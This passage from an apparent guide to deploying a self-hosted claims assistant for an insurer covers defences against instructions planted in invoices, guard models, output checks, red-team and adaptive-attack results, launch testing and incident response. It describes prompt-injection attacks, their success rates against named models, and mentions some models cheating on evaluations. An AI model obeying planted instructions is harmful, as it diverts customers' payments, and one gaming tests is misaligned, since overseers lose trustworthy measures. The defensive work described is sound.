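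Test results differ on how much such designs reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *AgentSys* (2026) isolates the reading of documents in a similar way and lets only short values in a fixed format reach the main agent. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, 0.78 percent of attacks succeeded against the full system and 2.19 percent against isolation alone. The agent completed 64.36 percent of its tasks, compared with 63.54 percent without the defence, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second benchmark, 4.25 percent of attacks succeeded. For the insurer's 500 daily encounters, the full system's AgentDojo rate would mean about 4 failures a day, and the second benchmark's rate about 21.

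*INFUSE* found much less benefit and sometimes a far larger drop in completed tasks. It tested a CaMeL-style control that uses the user's request to determine which commands the agent may run, and blocks the rest. Attackers succeeded about as often as before, and the agents completed somewhat fewer tasks. Progent, another system of privilege controls, reduced the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models for which this was measured.

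These results are weaker evidence against CaMeL than they look. *INFUSE* tested a gate in front of the commands, without the separate quarantined model, and limits its conclusions to its own adaptations. Its results do suggest that a firm that adopts only one part of the design may gain little from it. The *AgentSys* figures come from the system's own developers, and *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) warns that many defences are reported to be both highly secure and highly useful while leaving out important components. It also says that attacks adapted to a particular defence can be much more effective than the fixed attacks used in most tests.

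The insurer's task is easier than building a general-purpose agent because its customers mostly ask for the same few things. Its engineers can write perhaps a dozen plans in advance ("report claim status", "compare invoice with limit") and let the model choose among them. This makes the claims assistant less flexible, but it hardly needs that flexibility, and planted instructions can't rewrite the plans.

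### Asking a person to approve

If the insurer does let the assistant change claims, it can require a person to approve each change. Suppose customers ask for 400 legitimate changes a day and planted instructions produce another ten. At three minutes each, reviewing 410 changes takes more than 20 hours a day. About 98 percent are fine, so reviewers will get used to clicking "approve". If they catch eight of the ten bad ones, two payments a day still go to the wrong account. At 2,000 euros each, that comes to about 1.5 million euros a year.

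When a reviewer is asked to approve a change to the plumber's bank details, the screen should show the old account number, the new one, and the document the new one came from, all taken directly from the database. It should omit the model's explanation for the change, because a hijacked model can write a reassuring one. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* similarly argues for replacing raw text with narrow, structured choices, partly because people can judge them more easily.

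The insurer should also confirm a change of bank details with someone who can know whether it is real. A customer can confirm a change to her own account in the insurer's app, as long as the insurer sends the request to a phone number it already had on file. But she doesn't know whether her plumber has changed banks, so a member of staff has to call the plumber, using the number from an earlier invoice rather than the one on the new invoice.

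## Checking answers before they reach anyone

An output check examines the answer itself, whereas an input check can only predict the answer from the question. A customer who asks how a burglar opened her lock without leaving marks may get a list of evidence to send in or instructions for opening locks. An innocuous question can also produce a stranger's address, a payment date that appears in no document, or unsafe code. A worrying question may get only a refusal, which doesn't need to be blocked.

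An output check can withhold a reply, but it can't undo anything the assistant has already done, such as changing a claim. The insurer therefore still needs the limits on what the assistant may do.

### Guard models that read the question and the answer

An answer such as "Yes, that would work" can't be judged without the question, so the guard model should receive both. A guard's score on questions is a poor guide to how well it classifies answers. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, compares guards on six public sets of questions and eight of answers. It also reports how often they flagged real chatbot conversations from WildChat, which the paper treats as harmless.

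| Guard | F1 on questions (%) | F1 on answers (%) | WildChat questions flagged (%) | WildChat answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83.3 | 88.1 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 81.4 | 86.6 | 13.0 | 3.9 |
| PGuard (one version) | 83.6 | 86.0 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 83.4 | 83.0 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 81.0 | 81.6 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 82.9 | 76.9 | 15.0 | 10.4 |

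A PolyGuard model scored highest on requests in the TRACE comparison, but in this comparison PolyGuard has the lowest score on answers and the most false alarms. The gaps between models can also be much larger on a single answer set than the averages suggest. On one of the eight sets, WildGuard's F1 was 42.9 percent and YuFeng-XGuard's was 91.0 percent.

Every guard flagged fewer answers than questions, probably because chatbots often reply harmlessly to questions that sound dangerous. The rate also depends heavily on the traffic. Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 3.9 percent of the WildChat answers but 0.5 percent of the answers to a set of simple instructions. The insurer's rate would probably fall between the two, since most of its traffic is routine but some concerns fires and assaults.

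PGuard reads the numbers that the main model computes while writing and turns them into risk scores, rather than running as a separate model. Self-hosting makes this check easier, because a vendor's customers never see those numbers. On a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard cut the server's output by at most 2.3 percent, whereas running a second large model as a guard can multiply the cost of serving by as much as 2.7. But the insurer would have to retrain PGuard for each new checkpoint, and a guard that relies on the main model's own computations may share that model's blind spots. All these figures come from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3Guard.

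A guard that reads a written policy needs a separate policy for answers. In a sample policy on dangerous activities, OpenAI lists refusals, warnings and advice to call poison control as allowed. Without such exceptions, a guard may block the replies that keep customers safe.

### Identifiers, links and code

Ordinary software can find text that has a fixed form. If the insurer's claim numbers consist of two letters and eight digits, a short pattern finds every number written that way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such tools are fast and consistent but miss problems that depend on context.

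Check digits reduce false alarms. A random 16-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing the standard test for payment cards. For a random string formatted like an IBAN (international bank account number), the chance is about one in 97.

The application also has to check whose claim number it has found, because a reply to a customer may include her own. It can use her login to identify her claim numbers and block any reply that contains any other claim number.

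The rule would still miss a mention of someone else's broken hip, since a diagnosis has no fixed form. Software that recognises names and addresses can catch some of these leaks, but it will miss others and flag some harmless text. The insurer should measure both kinds of error on its own letters, with its own customers' names. The permission check that keeps other people's claims out of the model's input is still the stronger protection.

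The insurer can set strict rules about format because its assistant's job is narrow. It can limit replies to 300 words, allow links only to its own website, and forbid code. A company that runs a coding assistant can't forbid code, but it can scan the code for insecure patterns. Meta's CodeShield, for example, looks for known weaknesses such as outdated cryptographic functions. It could easily miss a flaw specific to one application, such as a page that shows any customer's claim to anyone who is logged in.

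### Comparing the answer with its sources

Suppose the assistant writes, "Your policy covers burst pipes. Your excess is 250 euros. We will pay within five days." A source-support check splits this into three claims and compares each with the retrieved passages. If the passages confirm the cover and the excess but don't mention five days, the check flags the last claim. The check can't catch an error in the passages themselves, such as the advice in the withdrawn leaflet.

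*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested such checks on 2,700 answers in which people had marked unsupported passages. A trained detector flagged 916 answers, of which about 81 percent were faulty, and found 78.5 percent of all the faulty answers. A different model then checked individual claims within the flagged answers. It caught 86 percent of the unsupported claims, but only 40 percent of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Most claims are supported even in a faulty answer, so a checker has many chances to flag one wrongly.

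The detector was the best of five training runs. Two of the study's ten runs produced detectors that didn't work, and at least one of those detectors returned empty verdicts. The insurer's software must not count an empty verdict as approval.

Some published scores are much higher because the test used artificial errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained detector reached an F1 of 99.6 percent on errors that researchers had prompted a model to make, but 66 to 69 percent on errors that models made on their own. The insurer should therefore test its checker on real mistakes from its own assistant rather than on good answers with a wrong price typed in.

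Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels mark characters, words, names or whole sentences.

Two models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they approve unsupported claims, which is the error that matters most. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave 495 human-labelled claims to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to jev-1.13.0, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. Their accuracies were 73.8 and 73.3 percent, a difference well within chance, but Astra approved 14.1 percent of the unsupported claims while jev approved 23.2 percent.

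Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and jev about 5 cents. If the insurer's 100,000 daily answers contain three claims each, checking them all would cost about $2,700 a day with Astra and $14 with jev. If 2 percent of the claims, or 6,000 a day, were unsupported, Astra would approve about 850 of them and jev about 1,390. The insurer would pay roughly $5 for each additional error Astra caught, much less than one fallen ceiling would cost it. However, both models belong to outside companies, so the insurer would be sending those companies customer details that it may have chosen self-hosting to protect.

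Do Rosario and Atef, who work at CustomGPT.ai, also tried sending only jev's less confident verdicts to Astra. This cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand claims, but the combination still approved 19.2 percent of the unsupported claims. Sending Astra the same share of claims, chosen at random, worked about as well.

Small checkers also struggle with long documents because they can read only a limited amount of text. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu and He, 2026) found that they frequently miss evidence outside the part they are given. An insurer's checker could, for example, miss an exclusion on page 40 that contradicts a promise on page 3. The paper's own checker handles documents of up to 32,000 tokens and detected unsupported answers substantially better than checks on shortened text.

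### Holding, streaming or retracting an answer

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing words as the model generates them. If a check needs the complete answer, the deployer must either hold the words back until the check finishes or let the customer read them unchecked.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise. A small buffer collects the text up to a punctuation mark. The guard checks that chunk while the model writes the next one, and the customer sees only chunks that have passed. In the paper's simulation, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. The table applies those figures to a model that writes 40 tokens a second.

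| Method | First words appear after | Full answer appears after | What the customer may have read before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer, then check | 4.04 seconds | 4.04 seconds | Nothing |
| Pause the model to check each chunk | 0.29 seconds | 4.58 seconds | Chunks that passed earlier |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 0.29 seconds | 4.04 seconds | Chunks that passed earlier |
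| Show everything, check at the end, retract if necessary | Almost at once | 4.00 seconds | The whole answer |

On average across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe answers at some point. Checking in chunks tends to cause more false alarms because an answer may get 16 verdicts instead of one, and a single wrong verdict stops it. The safe answers in such tests often deal with risky subjects, so the insurer's false-alarm rate should be lower.

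PGuard scores the text as the model writes it. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3 percent within the first tenth of their length, but this figure excludes the unsafe answers it missed. A tenth of a 160-token answer is 16 tokens, enough for a name and a street address.

Streaming suits long answers whose harm builds up gradually. It suits the insurer less well, because one short phrase can leak personal data, and "You are covered" can come just before the exception that reverses it. The insurer should probably hold every answer that contains claims data or a statement about cover until it has been checked. Retracting such an answer after it appears, as DeepSeek does, would be too late. A four-second wait is tolerable if the screen shows that the assistant is working.

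### What a second check adds

The input check in the earlier example caught 90 of 100 harmful requests a day and missed 10. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to all ten, and an output check catches 80 percent of those answers. The number that reach customers is

100 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2

The 80 percent must be the catch rate for requests that have already passed the input check, which could be much lower than the rate on harmful answers in general. If the insurer uses the same guard model twice, or two guards that learned from similar data, a fraudster's reasonable tone may fool both. If the output check catches only 30 percent of what the input check missed, then

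100 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 7

still get through. Checks that work in different ways, such as a guard model and a comparison with the login, are less likely to fail on the same request.

To measure the second rate, the insurer has to run the output check on answers to harmful test messages that got past the input check. A set of 300 harmful messages would produce only about 30 such answers, and a result of 80 percent on 30 answers has a margin of error of about 14 points. To get 300 answers, the insurer would need about 3,000 harmful messages.

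The second check also adds false alarms. The input check wrongly blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. If the output check has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it blocks another 989 of the remaining 98,901, for a total of 1,988 a day. The insurer wrongly blocks about 124 more customers for each additional harmful answer it stops if the catch rate is 80 percent, and about 330 if it is 30 percent.

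A slower model could review only the flagged answers and release those it classifies as harmless. *PGuard* tested this arrangement on answers to simple instructions, and the share blocked fell from 0.215 to 0.056 percent. A similar reduction would bring the insurer's 989 extra false alarms down to about 260. As with DeepSeek's keyword list, though, the second stage can't catch what the first one missed, so the two or seven harmful answers would still get through.

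### After a block

When an output check blocks an answer, the customer has often done nothing wrong. She may have asked about her excess, and the model invented a payment date. Replying "I can't help with that request" would wrongly suggest that her question was the problem. The insurer can instead base the reply on what the check found.

| Finding | Response to the customer | Further action |
|---|---|---|
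| Help with fraud or violence | A brief refusal and a way to object | Staff look if the customer objects |
| Another customer's identifier | An apology and a link to her own claims page | Staff investigate at once, because an access control may have failed |
| A claim without support | The relevant passage from the booklet, or an offer to ask a colleague | Staff review a sample |
| A broken format rule | A new answer | The software records the fault |
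| Possible danger to life | A prepared message and a person | Trained staff take over |

Staff can't take over every blocked conversation, since 2,000 a day would need 100 hours of their time.

Generating a new answer takes little compute, but the answer has to pass the same check, and the insurer should allow only one or two retries. If the first answer and two retries are all bad, and the check misses 20 percent of bad answers, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

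The insurer could also repair the answer. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with text from the source, and rewriting them. Deletion kept 64 percent of the text and rewriting kept 80 percent. By one judging model's scores, deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting reduced it by 28. By another's, the reductions were only 4 and 2 points, though the methods ranked in the same order under all three judging models.

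Repairs can also damage good answers. Of the 176 flagged answers that human annotators had marked as clean, the system edited 83.5 percent. In one case from the study, it replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu. If an insurer's assistant writes, "We cover burst pipes unless the house has been empty for 30 days," and the checker wrongly flags the condition, deleting it creates a false promise. Showing the customer the original passage is safer than letting software edit a statement about her cover.

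### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

Blocking an answer is usually the cautious choice, but it can do harm when a customer may be suicidal. She may have told nobody else, and a refusal could discourage her from seeking help again.

Guard models check for harmful text, such as encouragement of suicide or details of methods, so they can miss a harmful omission. Suppose a customer writes, "Since the fire I don't see the point in going on. What is my excess?" and the assistant replies, "Your excess is 250 euros." A guard model could pass this reply because it is polite, correct and supported by the booklet, even though it ignores a possible suicide risk. The insurer therefore also needs a rule for what an answer must contain. If the input check flags possible danger to life, the application should send an approved message itself rather than rely on the model to write one.

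Clinicians should help write that message in each language the insurer's customers use. It should give the local emergency number and a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or 116 123 in the United Kingdom, and offer to connect the customer with a trained person. The application should keep the conversation open even if the customer has reached her daily limit. Someone must be available at night, or the message must say when a person will reply.

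Some of these messages are also ordinary insurance questions. "Does my life policy pay out after a suicide?" could come from a widow or from someone planning suicide. A guard model can't reliably distinguish the two, so a person should answer.

California's SB 243 probably exempts a customer-service assistant, but its rules are a useful minimum. The operator of a companion chatbot must publish its protocol for suicidal thoughts and refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, it must also report the number of these referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. OpenAI has published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, but none is specifically about suicide, so the insurer would have to write one for suicide itself.

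### Illegal sexual material

Child sexual abuse material could reach the insurer through photographs customers upload with their claims, or through an image tool like those the EU's ban covers. The usual steps of logging an item, showing it to reviewers and keeping it for later tests could be a crime with this material.

The usual tool for detecting known images is a perceptual hash. Unlike the hash of a model file, this code stays similar when somebody resizes or slightly edits a picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA works this way, and organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain supply lists of hashes to approved companies. A newly generated image won't match any hash on a list, so detecting it requires a classifier, whose result is much weaker evidence than a match.

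In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it, and to preserve what they reported for a year. The section doesn't require them to search for it. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It isn't clear whether an insurer with an upload button falls under either law, so its lawyers should settle this before launch, along with any duties under national law. Staff also need a short instruction not to copy or forward the item, to restrict access to it, and to call the named person who makes the report.

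The insurer can't test its protection against child sexual abuse material the way it tests its other protections. Making or possessing such material is a crime in most countries, and wanting to test a filter is generally no defence. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test models for this risk, but an ordinary insurer probably wouldn't qualify. The insurer can check that the matching software works by using harmless test images from the supplier, confirm that an alert reaches the right person, and ask the vendor of an image model who tested it and under what authority. If the vendor can't answer, the insurer can choose a tool that crops and brightens photographs without generating anything.

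## Testing before launch, monitoring and responding to incidents

The insurer now has a verified checkpoint, a gateway, limits on retrieval, and guard models for questions and answers. Testing each part on its own doesn't show how the assistant will respond to a customer, because each part changes what the next one receives. A retrieved leaflet can weaken a refusal, and a guard that works well on typed German may fail on a Turkish message after the mobile app strips its accents.

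### Testing the assistant as customers will use it

Ordinary settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a deployer may turn this off to save time. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports results for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, with reasoning on and off. On a test of dangerous requests, the model's risk score was 25.8 with reasoning on and 56.4 with it off (lower is better). When a question lacked a necessary fact, the model pointed this out 86 percent of the time with reasoning on and 37 percent with it off. An insurer that chose this model for its scores with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off, would be running a much riskier assistant than those scores indicated.

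The insurer should therefore build a full copy of the assistant, with the same checkpoint, precision, chat template, instructions, index and filters, and connect it to a claims database of invented customers. If each invented claim contains a unique string, software can detect a leak by searching the replies for that string. Every test should go through the gateway under a customer's login.

Claims staff should write the expected answers to ordinary questions. For the burst pipe, the answer must include turning off the water. The test set also needs longer conversations, because some attacks build up over several messages. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of weaknesses in open-weight models, recommends specific defences against such attacks, along with live monitoring and regular red teaming.

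Tests should pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one. For example, "How do I make the fire look accidental?" could go with "How do investigators tell whether a fire was accidental?" Scale AI's *Fortress*, the test behind the risk scores above, pairs its requests this way and reports a second score for how often the model refuses harmless requests. With reasoning on, the first stage of further training cut Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals of harmless requests. By the end of training, the risk score had fallen to 15.3, but those refusals had risen from their original 8.0 percent to 12.5 percent. A team that measured only risk would have missed this rise in refusals.

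Paired requests can also test for unfair treatment. Scale AI wrote 260 requests to sort or rank people by traits that the model had to guess, such as religion or national origin, and paired each with a lawful version of the same task. Another NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, declined 8 percent of the improper requests before further training and 59 percent afterwards, while completing nearly all the lawful ones. The improved model still went along with about four in ten improper requests, which matters if the insurer's staff later use the same checkpoint to choose which claims to investigate for fraud.

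The team should run the harmful requests once with the guards on and once with them off, because an active input guard would block most of them before they reached the model.

### Public tests of open-weight models

NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench on GitHub on 1 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it developed the suite with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that now belongs to the Linux Foundation. The suite combines the two companies' list of risks with tests for those risks and training methods for reducing them. A developer can test a model, retrain it and test it again. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, developed 12 of the tests with NVIDIA (Gray Swan, 2026). Cisco contributed models and tools for tasks such as protecting personal data and tracing a model's origin, according to *助力 AI 管控* on the Chinese technology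 site IT之家.

Model Risk Bench is a toolkit, so it doesn't rank models by a single score. The Nemotron figures above come from Scale AI, which contributed to the toolkit and both trained and tested the models. NVIDIA makes those models and leads the project that supplies the tests. The insurer can run the public tools on its own copy of the model to avoid relying on either company's numbers.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on the same day. The company, whose business is comparing AI models, measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. It ranks open and closed models on one leaderboard, so it is useful for drawing up a shortlist. But a closed model's refusal may come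 from a filter in the vendor's service, while an insurer hosting an open model gets only the refusals that come from the weights. Because the index measures refusals, it also can't show whether a model will obey an instruction in a plumber's invoice.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, also new that day, does cover planted instructions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3 percent of the time. NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 percent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, and the poor result for a model from NVIDIA, its partner, is some evidence that it does.

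The insurer can't simply multiply those percentages by its 500 daily encounters with planted instructions, because they cover up to 15 attempts each. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.943

and p is about 17 percent. The corresponding figure for Gemini is about 0.16 percent. At those rates, 500 encounters would lead to about 87 failures a day with the NVIDIA model and fewer than one with Google's. Real attempts are not independent, and a dishonest plumber is probably less skilled than Gray Swan's testers, so only the size of the gap is informative.

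Closed models don't always do better than open-weight ones. Open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on tests of whether a model cheats to get a good score, but the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 50.9 and 62.8 percent of cases, respectively.

CAISI, a US government body, has no model to sell, but the government does have a view on Chinese models. Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 tested resistance to attacks made through prompts, and the model's results on malicious instructions were fairly good. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards, however well it resists such attacks. For the insurer, an employee with access to the server is therefore a risk that no prompt test measures. CAISI's September evaluation of GLM-5.3 tested hacking skill, so it is more useful to governments than to a firm choosing a claims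 assistant.

### What adaptive attacks add

The questions in a published test don't change, and developers can train their models on them. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) examined how much this matters by comparing the three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8 on refusals, jailbreaks, planted instructions, protection of secrets, and faithfulness to sources. The first round used published tests. In the second, an AI agent running on GLM-5.2 studied each model's weak points, attacked them, and changed its approach when an attack failed. An attack counted as a success only if it worked again and a review did not find it to be a false positive.

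| Model | Score on published tests | Score under adaptive attack | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

An insurer that stopped after the published tests would have thought Kimi and Nemotron were nearly as safe as Claude. Nemotron's result on planted instructions is the most worrying for a claims assistant. Nemotron scored 99.4 on the published tests, but 11 of the agent's 12 attacks succeeded.

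The gap between Claude and the open models is too wide to be chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between Kimi and Nemotron, because the agent made only about 12 attempts for each model and subject and chose different attacks for each. The study counted a failure if forbidden content appeared in the model's written reasoning, even when the answer was a proper refusal. Failures confined to the reasoning matter less when the insurer runs the model, because it can remove the reasoning before it reaches the customer. The insurer must still keep secrets in that reasoning out of logs that many employees can read.

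The security company Superagent wrote the study, and Ubicloud, which sells cloud hosting, paid for it. Claude, one of the models tested, helped run the study and write it up. Superagent suggests that Claude did better mainly because Anthropic's service puts protections around the model, but acknowledges that it did not measure this. The explanation is doubtful for at least one kind of protection, because the scoring gave no model credit for requests that the provider blocked in advance. Better training may explain as much of the difference. The insurer can test Superagent's explanation on its own system by repeating the attacks with its guards on and off.

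### How many tests are enough

The limit of about 1 percent after 300 trials without a failure comes from a short calculation. With a true failure rate p and independent trials, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1 percent this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A system that fails once in a hundred times would complete 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20, so a test with no failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and three raise it to 2.6 percent. The insurer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to 0.1 percent.

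The harm from a 1 percent failure rate would depend on how often the situation arises. For planted instructions, it would mean up to five failures a day. If the 300 trials had instead tested whether an ordinary reply reveals a stranger's claim, finding no failures would still be compatible with 1,000 leaks a day.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who writes ten attacks and sends each with 30 different customer names has run closer to ten trials than 300. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. The calculation applies only to the kind of attack in the test set, as the fall in Nemotron's score shows.

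### A launch rule

To turn this into a rule, the insurer can first decide how many failures of each kind it will accept in a day. The limits below are examples. A system whose failure rate is right at the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the corresponding test.

| Failure | Occasions a day | Limit a day | Test that the assistant must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction changes an answer | 500 | 5 | 300 planted instructions, no failures |
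| A harmful request gets a harmful answer | 100 | 5 | 300 harmful requests, at most 8 failures |
| The filters block a harmless request | 99,900 | About 3,000 | 2,000 real past questions, at most 47 blocked |
| A reply contains another customer's claim | 100,000 | 0 | A review of the permission code, plus automatic tests with no failures |

No practical sample could prove the zero in the last row, so the insurer has to rely on ordinary software that takes the customer number from the login, and on engineers who read and test that software.

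A strict rule will sometimes reject a good system. If the true success rate of planted instructions were 1 in 1,000, the assistant would still fail its test about one time in four. After a failure, the team should find the cause, fix it, and test again with new messages. The team should not simply repeat the test until it passes, because a system with a 1 percent failure rate would have about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

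The insurer should also hire outsiders to attack the assistant for a week or two, adapting their attacks to what they learn. It can't estimate a failure rate from their results, so it needs a simpler rule for deciding whether to launch, such as postponing if they obtain another customer's data or make the assistant take an action that the customer did not request. If they do neither, the insurer can start with 1 percent of customers, about 1,000 requests a day, and read a far larger share of the conversations than it could after a full launch.

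### What to log and how long to keep it

After launch, nobody outside the insurer monitors the deployment. An attacker can download the same checkpoint and practise on his own machine, where he faces no daily limit and the insurer can't log his attempts, so the insurer may see only his final, successful message.

For each answer, the log should record:

- the time and a code that stands for the customer
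- the versions of the checkpoint, chat template, instructions, filters and index
- the identifier of every retrieved passage
- each lookup the assistant made, and for whose data
- the guard models' scores and what the application did with them
- the question and the answer

Storing the logs costs little, since 100,000 conversations a day at roughly 6 kilobytes each take up 600 megabytes. Privacy is the main constraint, because the logs will contain details of illnesses, burglaries and divorces. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a firm to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires, but sets no number of days, so the insurer needs a purpose and a period for each kind of record. The periods here are a starting point for its lawyers.

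| Record | Example period | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary conversations | 30 days | On-call engineers, who must record a reason |
| Flagged conversations and the decisions on them | 12 months | Reviewers and fraud staff |
| Versions and documents in use on each date, without customer data | 10 years | Engineers and lawyers |
| Conversations that become part of a claim or complaint | As long as the claim file | Claims staff |

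The ten years match the usual period for bringing a claim under the Product Liability Directive. If the insurer deletes ordinary text after 30 days, that could hurt its position if the customer with the broken arm complains in the third month. The insurer might therefore file any advice about safety or cover with her policy, as it would a letter.

### Signals of misuse and of failing filters

Suppose the output check normally blocks about 1,000 answers a day, nearly all of them harmless. The count will typically vary by chance by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) in either direction, so a day with 1,100 blocks is worth investigating. The insurer should compare that count with the same weekday in other weeks and allow for events such as storms. Daily totals can reveal a broken filter, but they would hardly change if an attacker raised the number of harmful answers from 2 to 10.

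Known test messages work better for checking whether the input filter still catches harmful messages. A program could send 50 harmful messages a day through the live system from a test account. If the filter normally catches 90 percent, it should stop about 45, and fewer than 39 would be a good reason to alert an engineer. The team should change the messages from time to time, or it will tune the filter to those 50.

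Misuse tends to show up in patterns across conversations. Several accounts may send the same unusual wording on the same evening, or one customer may get a dozen refusals and then an answer. If most of the replies blocked in a morning used the same retrieved passage, the document it came from probably contains a planted instruction. An attempt to look up anyone other than the logged-in customer should raise an alarm, even if the software blocked it.

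These signals need to reach different people. Engineers should get alarms about missing verdicts and unexpected lookups at any hour, while the fraud team can review suspicious patterns the next morning. Each week, someone from the claims department should also read a sample of statements about cover, because an engineer may not notice that an answer about excesses is wrong.

### An incident on a Sunday night

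On Friday, engineers rebuild the index, and a fault strips the access rights from 4,000 claim letters. At 2:10 on Sunday morning, the output check blocks three replies containing other people's claim numbers. The check can't detect replies that mention someone else's injury without a claim number, so some of those may already have reached customers.

1. Contain. The on-call engineer switches off the claims lookup and all retrieval from letters. She shouldn't need a manager's permission, and she should have practised it before launch.
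2. Switch to a safe mode. The assistant goes on answering from the public booklets and sends questions about claims to the ordinary claims page. Shutting it down completely could be worse. If one in ten of the day's 100,000 requests became a five-minute phone call, staff would spend 833 hours on them.
3. Preserve evidence. Before anyone repairs the index, she saves a copy of it with the logs and settings, and stops the automatic deletion of old records. The model may answer the same question differently next time, so rerunning the conversation is no substitute.
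4. Notify. She calls the privacy officer, who decides with the lawyers whom to tell. EU data protection law normally allows 72 hours for reporting a breach to the authority, and the EU's rules for financial firms can require a first report of a major incident within a day.
5. Correct. The team searches the logs for every passage that reached a customer who had no right to it. It finds 212 conversations, of which 31 contain a stranger's details, and the insurer can write to the people affected. The team then rebuilds the index and adds a rule that rejects any passage without an owner.
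6. Retest. The new fault becomes a permanent test. After the assistant has passed the launch rule again, the insurer restores claims questions for 1 percent of customers and then for the rest.

Without passage identifiers in the log, the team would have had to read a weekend's conversations to find those 31. If the model itself had been the cause, the insurer should also have told the vendor, though the vendor might have had no contractual duty to act.

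### Filters change faster than weights

An engineer can add a rule to the input policy, run the test set and install the change in one afternoon. If the rule blocks too many customers, the engineer can remove it in minutes. A new checkpoint takes longer because the team has to verify the files, quantise them, repeat any fine-tuning and run every test again. It may also behave differently in ways unrelated to the flaw.

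Computing time is often the smallest part of the delay. Scale AI's training against profiling took 27 hours of GPU time and cost about $186. Designing the 260 requests and their counterparts, and checking that the model had not got worse at other tasks, must have taken people much longer. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise firms to keep controls that they can update quickly, such as filters, access restrictions and rate limits, according to Help Net Security. They also warn that news of a flaw may prompt attackers to act as well as defenders.

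A quick filter is often only a temporary fix. It may catch the wording in the first reports of a new jailbreak but miss the next version, while a better checkpoint could resist both. The insurer can use the filter during the weeks it needs to test a new checkpoint.

No vendor will push updates to the insurer's server, so one named person should check every week for news in the vendor's repository, security notices for the inference server and other software, government evaluations, and public leaderboards. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend watching for new variants of the model and new kinds of misuse. For each item, that person should record whether it affects the insurer's version and what the insurer will do. For example, NVIDIA (2026) plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027. An insurer running an older Nemotron would then have to decide whether to switch to it, and its old test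 results would not apply to the new model.

### Staff, cost and the case for a hosted service

Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week. That requires five people, each working about 35 hours a week after allowing for holidays and sickness. They could also review the day's most serious flags, since 200 cases at three minutes each would take ten hours.

The table compares the yearly cost of self-hosting with that of a hosted model. It assumes six rented GPUs at $6.90 an hour, the price implied by Scale AI's training bill, and $90,000 for each full-time employee. The hosted service charges 0.35 cents a request. The salary, request fee and staff numbers are invented, and the insurer should replace them with its own figures.

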